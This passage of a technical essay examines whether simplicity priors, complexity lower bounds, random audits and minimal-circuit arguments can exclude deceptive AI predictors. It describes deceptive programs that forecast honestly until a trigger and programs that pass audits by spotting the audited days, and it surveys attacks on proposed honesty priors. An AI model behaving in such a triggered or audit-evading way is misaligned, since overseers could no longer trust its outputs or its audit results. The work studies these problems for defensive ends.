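Most people would call all these machines unnatural. If someone could define a natural machine, a certificate could refer to that one. An obvious requirement is short compilers to and from some familiar reference machine, which would exclude a machine with a million random bits built in.

Leike and Hutter work out the compilers for their dogmatic machine. Running ordinary programs on it takes about log(1/ε) extra bits, or 7 bits when ε is 0.01. In the other direction, the compiler's length is at most

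K(U) + K(policy) + K(ε) + a constant,

where K(U) is the length of the shortest program with which the reference machine can imitate itself. For a policy as simple as "do nothing", none of these terms need be large, so a requirement of short compilers might let the dogmatic machine through. They also point out that the requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine.

Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine by averaging over all universal machines. He expected unnatural machines to be hard to imitate. The ordinary machine has to read about a million bits before it can imitate the machine with s built in, which can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single 1. The weights for the average would come from a random walk that starts at any universal machine. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit and then treats the rest of its input as some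 other machine would. That other machine is the next stop, except that the walk skips machines that aren't universal. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, these could serve as the weights, and unnatural machines would get very little.

Müller proved that the walk has no stable frequencies. The proof constructs an infinite series of universal machines, M1, M2, M3 and so on, in which the walk passes from each machine M_i to the next with probability 1 − 2^−i. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that starts at M1 has at least that chance of moving along the series forever without returning.

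Some smaller families of machines have stable frequencies, but someone has to choose the family. If one family works, so does the family made by applying the same reversible recoding to every output, and the two assign different weights to the same strings. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. The theorem covers only the random walk, but the wider conclusion rests on a persuasive argument that any method would face the same problem.

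A recoding of this kind can reverse the flood example with very little code. Suppose the recoding leaves all forecasts alone until a certain future day and swaps "flood" and "no flood" from then on. Suppose also that on U the shortest program for the honest forecasts is 500 bits long and the shortest for the swapped forecasts is 540, with the extra 40 bits specifying the day and the swap. On the recoded machine, the swapped forecasts take 500 bits and the honest ones take 540. The honest program's advantage changes from 40 bits to −40, even though a compiler between the two machines, in either direction, takes only about 40 bits.

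This is Goodman's grue puzzle applied to machines. Neth contrasts "natural" machines, on which the simplest continuation of a long row of zeros is another zero, with "gruesome" ones, on which it is a one, and finds nothing in Solomonoff's theory that favours the natural ones. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, also sees no principled way to pick out the most natural machine. Sterkenburg draws on a proof by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter that the predictors Solomonoff's theory defines through universal machines are exactly the Bayesian mixtures over all the hypotheses the theory allows. Each mixture has its own choice of prior weights, so choosing a machine is the same as choosing a prior.

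Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on a choice of machine as "a serious flaw" and looked for an objective choice, but later came to accept it as a subjective part of a learner's prior information. That seems right, though some choices are still more sensible than others. People have good reasons to prefer a language that treats next Tuesday like any other day, for example. But those reasons are beliefs about the world, so a certificate based on such a language would have those beliefs as premises.

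### What the Chaitin bound measures

A similar dispute concerns the Chaitin bound, which Chaitin took to show that a theory's power depends on how much information its axioms contain. The logicians Michiel van Lambalgen and Panu Raatikainen reject this reading, arguing that the size of the bound reflects how programs are coded as strings rather than the theory's strength.

A machine can be designed so that set theory and ordinary arithmetic have the same Chaitin bound, even though arithmetic is far weaker. On input "0", this machine lists the proofs of set theory until one establishes "K(x) > 1" for some x, with K measured on this same machine, and then prints x. All other programs start with a 1. If set theory proved such a statement, the one-bit program "0" would print x, making the statement false. So if set theory is sound, its Chaitin bound on this machine is one bit. Arithmetic has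 the same bound because set theory can prove everything that arithmetic can.

The second machine runs only programs that begin with a million zeros. It removes those zeros and runs the rest as U would. Even a weak theory of arithmetic can prove that no program shorter than a million bits prints anything on this machine, so it can prove "K(x) > 999,999" for every string x.

In both examples, a theory still can't prove a lower bound greater than its own complexity plus a constant, as Chaitin showed. But the critics are right that the constant can be far larger than the theory's complexity, so we can learn little about the theory from the size of the bound alone. We can't learn much about safety from it either. With the second machine, it is easy to prove that every deceptive hypothesis has at least a million bits, but every honest predictor also becomes a million bits longer, so the difference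 in length between the two stays the same.

### Choosing the language for safety

If designers are free to choose the machine and already have an honest predictor h, it is in one sense easy to choose a machine that favours honesty. They can build one that runs h on input "0" and requires every other program to begin with forty 1s. h then has a weight of one half, while all the other programs together have a weight of at most 2^−40. As long as h fits the data, even a learner that averages over all hypotheses gives the others less than one part in 500 billion of the total weight. Requiring more 1s would make the gap as large as the designers liked.

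Such a certificate is only as reliable as the assumption that h is honest, which the designers wanted the learner to establish. If h makes a single false forecast, the data eliminate it, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights.

A more useful method would favour honest programs without anyone having to write one first. In 2021 Christiano proposed a partial method for systems that learn to answer questions in ordinary language from answers that people wrote. Suppose the flood forecaster also answers questions such as "Did the river rise last night?" An honest answerer contains a model of the world and a translator that puts the facts in the model into English. An imitator contains the same model but uses it to predict what a person would answer. The two agree as long as people answer correctly. If someone tampers with the river gauge so that people miss a rise, the honest answerer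 reports the rise, while the imitator says, as people would, that the river did not rise.

The imitator may well be shorter than the translator. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), Evan Hubinger, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, argues that the translator has to specify what English sentences mean, while the imitator can treat a question as a string of characters to show to the simulated person. A world model that includes people contains a lot of information about language, which the translator might reuse. But that information may be hard to extract if the model represents people as networks of neurons, and if the model also represents people's errors, a translator copied from it may copy them.

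In Christiano's illustration, the translator takes 10,000 bits and the imitator's code takes 1,000, on top of a world model of N bits. An ordinary preference for short programs would favour the imitator by 9,000 bits. The proposal is to change the prior so that the translator saves at least as many bits as it adds. The learner's program contains both parts, which Christiano calls heads, and the prior generates it in two stages. The first stage produces the two heads and the part of the world model that doesn't concern people. The second adds the part that does, and keeps only those versions in which the two heads give the same answers on the training questions.

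Once the translator has fixed what sentences mean, the model of people no longer needs to specify this separately. If only one in 2^10,000 of the possible models of people uses English in a way that matches the translator, the requirement of agreement saves 10,000 bits. The total is then

N + 10,000 + 1,000 − 10,000 = N + 1,000 bits,

the same as for the imitator alone. At best, then, the change removes the imitator's advantage. To tip the balance, Christiano wanted to add questions on which a slower and more careful procedure had caught people's mistakes. The whole scheme assumes that the training answers contain no errors that the imitator could predict, since each such error would count in the imitator's favour.

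Hubinger tested the idea as a contest in which a defender proposes a prior and an attacker looks for a dishonest program that does at least as well under it. The attacker found several. The new prior lets a program impose a condition on its world model with almost no penalty, and the condition need not serve honesty. A dishonest program can instead require that one half of each input be predictable from the other half. That condition may determine most of the world model, including how people use language, so also requiring agreement would reduce an honest program's penalty very little further. Hubinger considered this attack probably the most damaging to the original version.

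The defender can respond by requiring agreement on all possible inputs, so that the condition no longer carries information about the training data. But people can't answer every possible question correctly, so the program needs a test of which questions a person would understand. An attacker can satisfy this version by simulating people who understand nothing, so that the heads never have to agree and the condition no longer offsets the translator's 10,000 bits. Hubinger calls this the "rocks for brains" problem and thinks it is basically fatal to the revised version, unless someone can define a large set of basic questions without referring to a model of people. Hubinger thinks such a definition might not be very hard to find, and has partial fixes for some of the other attacks, but every version of the prior was still vulnerable to at least one attack.

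A follow-up, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, considers the possibility that an AI system models the world quite differently from people. English has a fairly simple meaning in terms of how people model the world, but if the AI's model is different, it is less clear what the translator should translate. This line of work led to the research problem called Eliciting Latent Knowledge. Christiano's Alignment Research Center published a report and ran a contest on the problem, as *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* recounts.

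In Solomonoff's theory, a hypothesis needs a pointer to the learner, and this pointer takes few bits for the simulated universes in the malign prior argument. In the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, also from 2021, a hypothesis instead describes a universe and the computations that take place in it. The agent knows its own source code and finds itself among those computations, so no hypothesis gains weight by having a shorter pointer to the agent's sensors.

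Under this theory, the designers must state the agent's goals in terms of which computations take place, not what the agent observes. The mathematics also restricts those goals. Roughly, an additional computation can't make an outcome worse, which is hard to reconcile with wanting to prevent suffering in a simulation. The theory addresses one way that deceptive hypotheses can be short, but it gives no lower bound on the length of other deceptive hypotheses. Its prior still favours simple hypotheses, and which hypotheses are simple still depends on the programming language someone chooses.

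## Which lower bounds can be proved?

On a fixed machine, the most direct way to prove that no short program prints x is to determine what every short program does. Chaitin's theorem allows such proofs up to some number of bits. The hard part is again the programs that keep running. Mathematicians have worked on a closely related task, the busy beaver problem, since 1962, and their progress shows roughly how far this method can go.

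### Settling every short program

*The Busy Beaver Competition* (Michel, 2009) sets out the rules devised by the mathematician Tibor Rado. The programs are Turing machines. Each has n states and works on an endless tape of cells that hold a 0 or a 1 and all start at 0. For each state and each symbol the machine may read, a table specifies what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. An entry in the table can also tell the machine to stop. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that eventually stops. For one to four states, the values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

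Anyone who knows S(n) can identify the n-state machines that never stop. For example, a four-state machine that has taken 108 steps will never stop. One can therefore run every n-state machine for S(n) steps and list the tapes left by those that stop. If a string is not on the lists for n or fewer states, producing it takes a machine with more than n states. This is a lower bound on the string's description length, measured in states instead of bits.

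A five-state machine's table has ten entries, each with 24 options (two symbols, two directions, and six places to go, counting the stop). That makes 24^10 machines, or about 63 trillion, so picking one out takes about 46 bits. (Michel uses a stricter rule for the last step, which leaves 21^10 machines, or about 44 bits.) In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration called bbchallenge proved that no five-state machine that stops runs for longer. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) credits some contributors with general tests, such as one that detects loops, for settling many machines at once, and others with separate proofs for "sporadic" machines that the tests had missed. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, confirmed the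 result.

The collaboration also proved that no five-state machine stops with more than 4,098 ones on its tape. A machine that prints 5,000 ones and stops must therefore have at least six states. This is the kind of lower bound a certificate needs, because a computer can check it and it covers every possible way of printing the ones. But the bound reaches only 46 bits, and the proof came 35 years after the discovery of the record machine.

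| States | Bits to pick out one machine | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 | All settled |
| 5 | 46 | All settled in 2024 |
| 6 | 58 | 608 machines unsettled, up to equivalence, on 30 October 2026 |
| 20 | 256 | Scott Aaronson conjectures that set theory cannot settle them all |
| 215 | about 4,200 | Set theory cannot settle them all, if it is sound |

The figures for six states come from BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. Volunteers have run all the remaining machines for ten trillion steps, but longer runs may never settle whether they stop. Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* reports that in 2022 Pavel Kropitz showed that a six-state machine can stop after more steps than a tower of fifteen tens (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on). By June 2025 the bound had grown to a tower of more than eleven million tens.

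One of the unsettled machines, Antihydra, almost certainly runs for ever, judging by a probability argument. Nobody can prove it, because a proof would require solving a problem much like the Collatz problem, which mathematicians have been stuck on for decades. The Collatz problem asks whether you always reach 1 if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number by three times itself plus one. So a proof about all 58-bit programs already has to include the answer to a hard question in number theory.

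### Where set theory gives out

For some larger machines, the standard axioms of set theory are too weak to prove that the machine never stops. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* describes a machine with 215 states that searches all the proofs of standard set theory and stops if it finds one of 0 = 1. If set theory is consistent, the machine runs for ever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, set theory cannot prove this. The smallest number of states such a machine needs is unknown. The first one, which Adam Yedidia and Aaronson built in 2016, had 7,910. The record was 432 in August 2025, and four people reduced it to 215 between 11 and 21 October 2026, partly with the help of ChatGPT and Claude.

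The table of a 215-state machine takes about 4,200 bits, far fewer than the 100,000 bits that Shen gives as a rough ceiling for the Chaitin bound. But 4,200 bits is not itself a ceiling for that bound, because a theory that can't settle whether a machine stops may still prove that it never prints x, for instance by proving that it never writes two ones in a row. The machine that gives the Chaitin bound has to search for a proof of "K(x) > n" and print x, which takes more code than searching for a proof of 0 = 1. Both searches use the same code to list proofs, however, and that code evidently fits into 4,200 bits. The Chaitin bound for set theory is therefore probably much lower than 100,000 bits on a machine that reads such tables. It may even be close to the 5,025 bits in the earlier example, although that example used an invented figure.

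The practical limit comes much sooner for the flood forecaster. Its honest predictor is 500 bits long, so producing a certificate by this method would require settling what about 10^150 programs do, including every one that encodes a hard problem in number theory.

### Counting programs without running them

A different kind of proof works for strings of any length and doesn't require running a single program. There are 2^m − 1 strings shorter than m bits, so there are at most that many programs shorter than m bits, and each prints at most one string. There are 2^n strings of length n. The share of them with complexity below n − c is therefore less than

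2^(n−c) / 2^n = 2^−c.

Take n = 1,000 and c = 20. Fewer than 2^980 programs are shorter than 980 bits, so fewer than one in 2^20 (1,048,576) of the 1,000-bit strings have a complexity below 980. If you toss a coin 1,000 times, the chance of getting one of these strings is less than one in a million.

This argument holds for every machine, even the one with a deceptive program built in. That machine has a one-bit program for one output, but no machine can have short programs for more than a few strings. Changing the machine changes only which strings have them. Designers who choose a language before tossing the coins can therefore ignore the invariance constant.

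Counting shows how many complex strings there are but doesn't identify any of them. To prove that a particular 1,000-bit string has a complexity of at least 980, someone would have to show that none of about 10^295 shorter programs prints it. By Chaitin's theorem, a standard formal theory cannot prove a lower bound near the true complexity of a typical million-bit string, although it can easily prove that almost all strings of that length are complex.

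One can get round this by tossing coins and adopting "K(x) is high" as an axiom for the resulting string x. With 1,000 tosses and the axiom "K(x) ≥ 980", the chance that the axiom is false is below one in a million. But the axiom is of little use for proving anything unrelated to x. Suppose that a statement S, say a lower bound for the flood records, followed from this axiom for at least one in 2^20 of the possible strings x. The original theory could prove that each of those axioms implies S. It could also prove, by counting, that at least one of them is true. It could therefore prove S without a new axiom. So if the original theory cannot prove S, the chance of drawing an axiom that does is less than one in a million. Laurent Bienvenu and colleagues developed this argument in *The Axiomatic Power of Kolmogorov Complexity*.

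What the axiom does provide is lower bounds for anything that contains x. Shen proves that a computable transformation f can raise complexity by at most a constant, so K(f(y)) ≤ K(y) + c_f. If f recovers x from y, it follows that

K(y) ≥ K(x) − c_f.

If a short procedure can recover x from a program, the program must be nearly as long as the shortest description of x, however x is encoded in it. Designers can use this bound by making a deceptive program depend on a random choice they make.

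### Making deception depend on a random choice

Suppose the designers have 1,000 days of river data and toss coins to choose 500 of them for an audit. Consider a program that forecasts correctly on exactly those 500 days and wrongly on the other 500. Anyone who has this program and a record of the river can recover the designers' choice by running the program on all 1,000 days and marking the days on which it was right. Write A for the set of audited days and c′ for the length of the code that makes the comparison. Then

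length(program) + c′ ≥ K(A | river record).

There are about 2^994.7 ways to choose 500 days out of 1,000. More generally, a formula of Claude Shannon's that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff prove in their 2008 survey implies that it takes N bits to pick out half of N items, minus a small term that grows like log N. Fewer than 2^974 programs are shorter than 974 bits, so the chance that any of them produces A from the river record is less than one in a million. Apart from that small risk,

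length(program) ≥ 974 − c′.

The honest predictor of 500 bits doesn't need to know A, because it is right on every day. The designers therefore have a gap of at least 474 − c′ bits against this kind of deception. This result requires only that they choose the days at random and that the river record doesn't reveal their choice. They don't need to assume anything about how the deceptive program works inside, or to run it for ever.

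A deceiver that is wrong on fewer days needs fewer bits. Suppose a program is wrong on k of the 1,000 days. The chance that a random audit of half the days misses all of its errors is at most 2^−k. There are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so the chance that any of them makes at least k errors and passes the audit is less than 2^(m−k). For k = 100 and m = 80, this is below one in a million. It is therefore safe to assume that a program that passes the audit and is wrong on at least 100 days has at least 80 bits. But this argument excludes a program about as long as the honest predictor only if that program is wrong on hundreds of days. A program with a single error has an even chance of passing, whatever its length.

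The bound also fails if the program's input reveals which days the designers are auditing. If an inspector's name appears in the files for those days, a short instruction to check for the name replaces the 974 bits. A public event is an even simpler trigger. The wrapped predictor from the earlier example, which is triggered by floods on three consecutive days, passes every audit before then, whichever days the designers choose. Its overhead is still only 30 bits because it needs no information about the audit. Random audits add many bits to a deceptive program only if it has to contain information about the designers' secret choices.

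### Limits on running time

Many of these difficulties arise because there is no limit on how long a program may run. Time-bounded complexity, K^t(x), sets one: it is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. A single round of Shen's procedure can compute it by running every candidate program for t steps and noting the shortest that prints x.

There are 2^41 − 1 programs of up to 40 bits, or about 2.2 trillion, so running them all with a limit of a billion steps each takes up to 2.2 × 10^21 steps. A processor that makes a billion steps a second would need about 70,000 years. A million such processors would finish in about 25 days, and if none of the programs had printed x, the designers would have proved that K^t(x) is more than 40. Each additional bit doubles the number of steps. For 50 bits, the same million processors would need about 71 years, and running every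 program of up to 500 bits, the length of the honest flood predictor, is infeasible.

Chaitin's theorem doesn't limit these proofs. A complete record of the runs is a proof, so even a weak theory of arithmetic can prove every true statement of the form "K^t(x) > n". But this proof is about as long as the computation, and designers would want a short certificate that anyone can check quickly.

Upper bounds on K^t(x), like those on K(x), have short proofs, because a short enough program that prints x within the time limit proves the bound. Problems where every correct "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly make up the class NP. A lower bound is a "no" answer, and nobody knows a general way to give short proofs of "no" answers for problems like this one.

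### Why short certificates seem unlikely

Cryptography provides the main reason to doubt that a general method exists. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long one that no fast test can tell apart from coin tosses. Suppose a generator with 2,000 bits of code turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. Each output then has a time-bounded complexity of at most about 2,256 bits, as long as t gives the generator time to finish. A string of a million real coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity above 999,980 bits.

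Suppose a fast procedure certifies "K^t(x) > 3,000" for at least 1% of random strings and never certifies a falsehood. It would certify at least 1% of the coin-toss strings and none of the generator's outputs, so it would be a fast test that tells the two apart. If the generator is secure, no such procedure exists, so a fast method cannot certify even 3,000 bits for more than a tiny share of strings whose complexity is close to a million.

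Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich made this kind of argument in the 1990s about circuits, which are networks of logic gates. Many proofs that a function needs a large circuit identify a property that many random functions have and no function with a small circuit has. A fast test can recognise the property from a function's complete table of outputs. Razborov and Rudich called such proofs natural and showed that, if strong enough pseudorandom generators exist, no natural proof can establish that a function needs circuits larger than every polynomial size, because the test would distinguish random functions from pseudorandom ones. Their theorem does not rule out other kinds of proof, but few are known.

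For programs with a time limit, the connection with cryptography goes both ways. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs, and much of cryptography, including private-key encryption and digital signatures, depends on such functions. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in 2020 that one-way functions exist if and only if time-bounded complexity, K^t, is mildly hard to compute on average, where the time limit t is a polynomial in the length of the string. "Mildly hard" means that every fast algorithm gets at least a certain share of strings wrong, and this share shrinks no faster than polynomially as the strings grow. A fast program that almost always computed K^t correctly would therefore break these cryptographic systems, and a proof that no such program exists would establish for the first time that one-way functions exist.

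These results concern algorithms that work quickly without help. A certificate could be very hard to find and still easy to check, as a mathematical proof often is. Rudich conjectured in 1997 that some generators are secure even against tests that receive a helpful hint with each string. If he is right, no test of reasonable size can accept a noticeable share of random strings, given the best possible hint for each, while rejecting every output of the generator. Almost all random strings would then have no short certificate of high time-bounded complexity. Rudich's conjecture is a stronger assumption than the existence of ordinary generators and has much less evidence for it.

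A certificate against fast deceptive hypotheses would meet the same obstacle because, as with K(x), a lower bound on the length of fast deceptive programs is also a lower bound on K^t(x), to within a few bits. But all these arguments are about random strings or averages over strings. River records are far from random, and none of the results rules out a short certificate for one particular record.

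### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), one of the best-known assumptions about hard problems, turned out to be false in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999 for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. ETH held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

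OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October. Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reports that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies' algorithms take about

2^(n log log n / √log n)

steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. For large enough n, the exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. It is still larger than n^0.99, so the saving is slight.

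Many results on the difficulty of other problems had assumed the ETH or a stronger version called SETH, which was refuted along with it. One example, from Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), is the claim that the obvious way to find k people who all know each other in a network of n people is essentially the best. Fortnow points out that such claims may still be true, since only the argument for them has failed. The new algorithm gives no improvement for some other problems, such as the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting them as 3-SAT takes too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds a similar obstacle for several problems whose solutions must be connected, where the obvious encoding needs about n log n variables.

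In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It states that for every ε above zero, no algorithm solves the general satisfiability problem in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, where L is the length of the input. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict this hypothesis, and many of the lost lower bounds still follow from it with a slightly smaller exponent. For example, the ETH implied that colouring a network of n points with three colours, so that no two linked points match, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some positive c. The older hypothesis still rules out an algorithm that takes 2^(n^0.99) steps.

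The loss is worse for bounds that depended on a logarithmic factor, including one on minimal circuits. In 2020 Rahul Ilango used the ETH to show that finding the smallest circuit for a partly specified table of N outputs takes more than polynomial time. His proof used a puzzle on a k × k grid, where N is roughly 2 to a constant multiple of k and solving the puzzle takes about 2^(k log k) steps under the ETH. For a closely related grid problem, Brunner and colleagues can recover a bound of only 2^(k^(1−ε)). A bound that weak for Ilango's puzzle would be less than the time it takes to read his table, so his argument would prove nothing.

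His conclusion has other support. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022, without the ETH, that the same circuit problem is NP-hard under randomised reductions, so a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. He proved the same about finding the shortest time-limited program that matches a string with some symbols left blank. Neither problem has a fast algorithm if NP contains problems that no fast randomised algorithm can solve, but nobody has proved that it does. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, was also still open on 3 December, when Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

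The theorems of Razborov and Rudich and of Liu and Pass don't rely on the ETH, and neither does Rudich's conjecture. The refutation doesn't contradict the assumptions behind them either. Razborov and Rudich assume that some generator takes at least 2^(n^ε) steps to break, where n is the length of the seed and ε is a fixed number above zero. Trying all the seeds takes about 2^n steps, and the new algorithm would typically be slower because describing the generator as a 3-SAT formula usually requires many more than n variables.

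The discovery can make lower bounds on K^t(x) faster to compute only when the time limit t is barely longer than the program. Deciding whether a short program prints x within t steps is a problem in NP, and *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extends the saving to all such problems. But the exponent in the new bound, T log log T / √log T, depends on the total running time T of one guess and its check, including the program's t steps. For a limit of a billion steps, this exponent is about 900 million, whereas running every program of up to 40 bits takes about 2^71 steps.

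Even for 3-SAT, the improvement begins far beyond any practical input size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the company's algorithm is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the same general design can bring any improvement on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables. No computer could store an input of that size, so the million processors would still need 25 days to exclude programs of up to 40 bits for the flood forecaster.

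## Do limits on running time or circuit size exclude deception?

Limits on running time make lower bounds checkable in principle, though establishing them takes a lot of computation. The limits could also change the complexity gap between deceptive and honest programs, because a deceptive program would have to use some of its limited computation for reasoning that an honest predictor doesn't need.

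In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano asked whether minimizing circuit size is enough to exclude "daemons", defined structurally as programs with goals of their own that predict well only while this serves those goals. The minimal circuit for a task is the one with the fewest logic gates that performs it to a required standard. The circuits he considered have no loops, so each gate operates once per input.

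Christiano suspected that the answer was no. Suppose a flood forecaster's circuit has 10,000 gates, and 1,000 of them work out whether accurate forecasts currently serve its goals. If the answer is "yes" on every input that counts towards the required standard, replacing those gates with a constant "yes" gives a 9,000-gate circuit that makes the same forecasts on those inputs and can never switch to false ones. The original circuit was therefore not minimal.

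Turning this into a proof would require showing that every daemon has a smaller replacement. Christiano saw two difficulties. Nobody has an exact definition of a daemon, and a daemon's circuit might be obfuscated, meaning scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work out which gates do what. No efficient procedure could then turn the circuit into a smaller one. This blocks the most natural method of proof, but it doesn't refute the conjecture, which requires only that a smaller circuit exists. Obfuscation also usually adds gates, so an obfuscated circuit is unlikely to be minimal.

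The intuition applies to fewer cases than it first seems to. Wei Dai pointed out in the discussion of Christiano's question that evolution gave people a taste for rich food instead of a wish to maximise their descendants, because working out what maximises descendants takes too much computation. A minimal circuit might contain useful subgoals for the same reason, and keep pursuing them when conditions change. Christiano agreed, and said that the original argument plausibly covers only a daemon that predicts well as a means to some other end.

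### A circuit that searches for programs

Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) argues that the smallest circuit for some tasks may contain a learning procedure, and that a learning procedure with few gates need not find programs with few gates. It will tend to find the programs that are easiest to reach, which are probably those with short descriptions. A short deceptive program could therefore still arise inside the smallest circuit.

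The proof treats each task T as a Markov decision process, with a set of states, the actions available in each, probabilities for the starting state and for each move to a new state, and a reward for each action. A policy π chooses an action in every state, and V_T(π) is its expected total reward. C(π, x) means that π behaves deceptively in state x. A policy counts as deceptive if C(π, x) holds for at least one state x.

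Suppose that, for some set of tasks, the minimal circuit first searches for a good policy and then runs it. For example, there might be 1,000 tasks, each of which is to make forecasts for a different river, given that river's records. The minimal circuit, π_learn, is the smallest circuit whose average reward over the 1,000 tasks is at least some number B. Suppose also that for one river, T_bad, the search finds a deceptive policy, and π_learn runs it.

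The next step merges the 1,000 tasks into a single task, T*. Its states are the states of all the separate tasks, labelled so that none coincide. Each starting state has a thousandth of its former probability. Moves and rewards within a river's task stay as they were, and no move leads from one river to another. A policy's expected reward on the merged task is then its average over the separate ones:

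V_T*(π) = (1/1,000) × (sum of V_T(π) over the 1,000 tasks).

A circuit therefore reaches B on T* exactly when it reaches an average of B on the original set, so π_learn is the smallest circuit that meets the requirement in both cases. π_learn behaves deceptively in at least one state of T_bad, and T* includes all the states of T_bad. So the minimal circuit for the single task T* is deceptive.

Hubinger grants that this circuit, in a sense, searches as well as it can for a policy that solves the problem and then runs it. The danger comes from the policy it finds.

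### What the proof assumes

A commenter on Hubinger's post noticed that the proof uses no property of C. Every step would still hold if one replaced "behaves deceptively" with "outputs a 1". The proof also doesn't use the assumption that π_learn performs a search. It shows that if the minimal circuit for some set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, then the minimal circuit for some single task is deceptive. The converse is immediate, because a single task is also a set of one.

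Hubinger agreed that the result is more general than it looks, but replied that the detail about search makes the assumptions plausible. This is fair, and it means that the result depends almost entirely on two assumptions. One is that searching for a policy takes fewer gates than any other way of solving the tasks. Hubinger's evidence is that people use machine learning to solve problems such as "classify this image according to this training data". The other is that the search finds a deceptive policy for at least one task. Without such a policy the merged task would be harmless, and whether the search finds one depends on the unsettled arguments about whether short programs are deceptive.

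The room for deception also depends on the required standard, B. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and B is 0.99, a circuit can fail completely on ten of the 1,000 rivers. If the designers demanded a perfect score on every river, a deceptive policy could make its harmful forecast only where the reward didn't count it, such as on a day after scoring had ended. A stricter standard therefore leaves fewer opportunities for deception, but it still allows the cases that most people who worry about deception are worried about.

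### Would a lookup table be smaller?

Another commenter disputed the assumption about search. If a circuit must be as small as possible, the search seems unnecessary, because one could replace it with the policy it would have found. People use machine learning to recognise images because they don't know how to write the program directly, but that doesn't show that a directly written program would be larger. In the extreme case, the circuit could be a giant lookup table that stores the right answer for every input.

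Hubinger expected the table to be smaller than the learning circuit when there are few tasks and larger when there are many. Suppose a ready-made forecaster takes 5,000 gates per river, and a circuit that can learn any river from its records takes 2 million. For fewer than 400 rivers, the ready-made forecasters need fewer gates in total. For more than 400, the learning circuit is smaller because its size doesn't depend on the number of rivers.

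The commenter also treated the smallest circuit as the fastest program, and later withdrew this. A program can keep a big table in memory and read only one entry, but a circuit must contain gates for the whole table. For 20-bit inputs, a program can find the entry in a few dozen steps, while a circuit for a table with no pattern typically needs tens of thousands of gates. Christiano made the same distinction in a comment on *Should we rely on the speed prior for safety?* (Carauleanu, 2021), and basically agreed that a table always beats learning if programs may skip the parts they don't need. Hubinger's argument is therefore stronger for circuit size than for running time.

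Hubinger's other example was the task of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. Gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step downhill, is hard to improve on for this task, and a table of answers for a large collection of functions would require a large circuit. A minimal circuit could therefore plausibly contain a search. But this search outputs a point, which can't be deceptive. The reduction needs a task for which the smallest circuit searches through policies, and the commenter still expected good direct methods to do better on such a task.

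The best solution may also combine stored answers with search. In the comments on Carauleanu's post, gwern described chess endgames, for which complete tables fill petabytes while a program that computes them takes kilobytes. A learner that had to limit both space and time would probably store the most common endgames and calculate the rest. Such a program contains some search, but nobody has shown whether it is the kind that could find a deceptive policy.

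### Predicting an opponent

*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* cites a second counterexample, from Vanessa Kosoy, which needs no learning procedure inside the circuit. Suppose we play a series of games and train a circuit to predict our opponent's moves, so that we can choose the best replies. To predict well, the circuit may have to contain a model of this adversary. Kosoy adds that the later games differ from the training games and that the opponent knows this in advance. This is meant to answer the objection that we asked for an adversary and got one.

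During training, the opponent imitates a different player, one who looks for a strategy whose best reply is as easy as possible to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, the imitated player might always choose rock, so we learn to play paper and win. When the real games begin, the circuit still predicts rock, we still play paper, and the opponent plays scissors and wins. In a game this simple, the circuit can just store "rock". In a complicated game, the smallest accurate predictor may have to repeat the imitated player's search for a strategy, in which case it contains an agent working out how to set us up for a loss.

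This circuit is deceptive by the behavioural definition. An honest predictor would also have to represent the opponent's plan for the later games, which takes more gates and does not improve performance in training. A preference for small circuits therefore favours the deceptive one.

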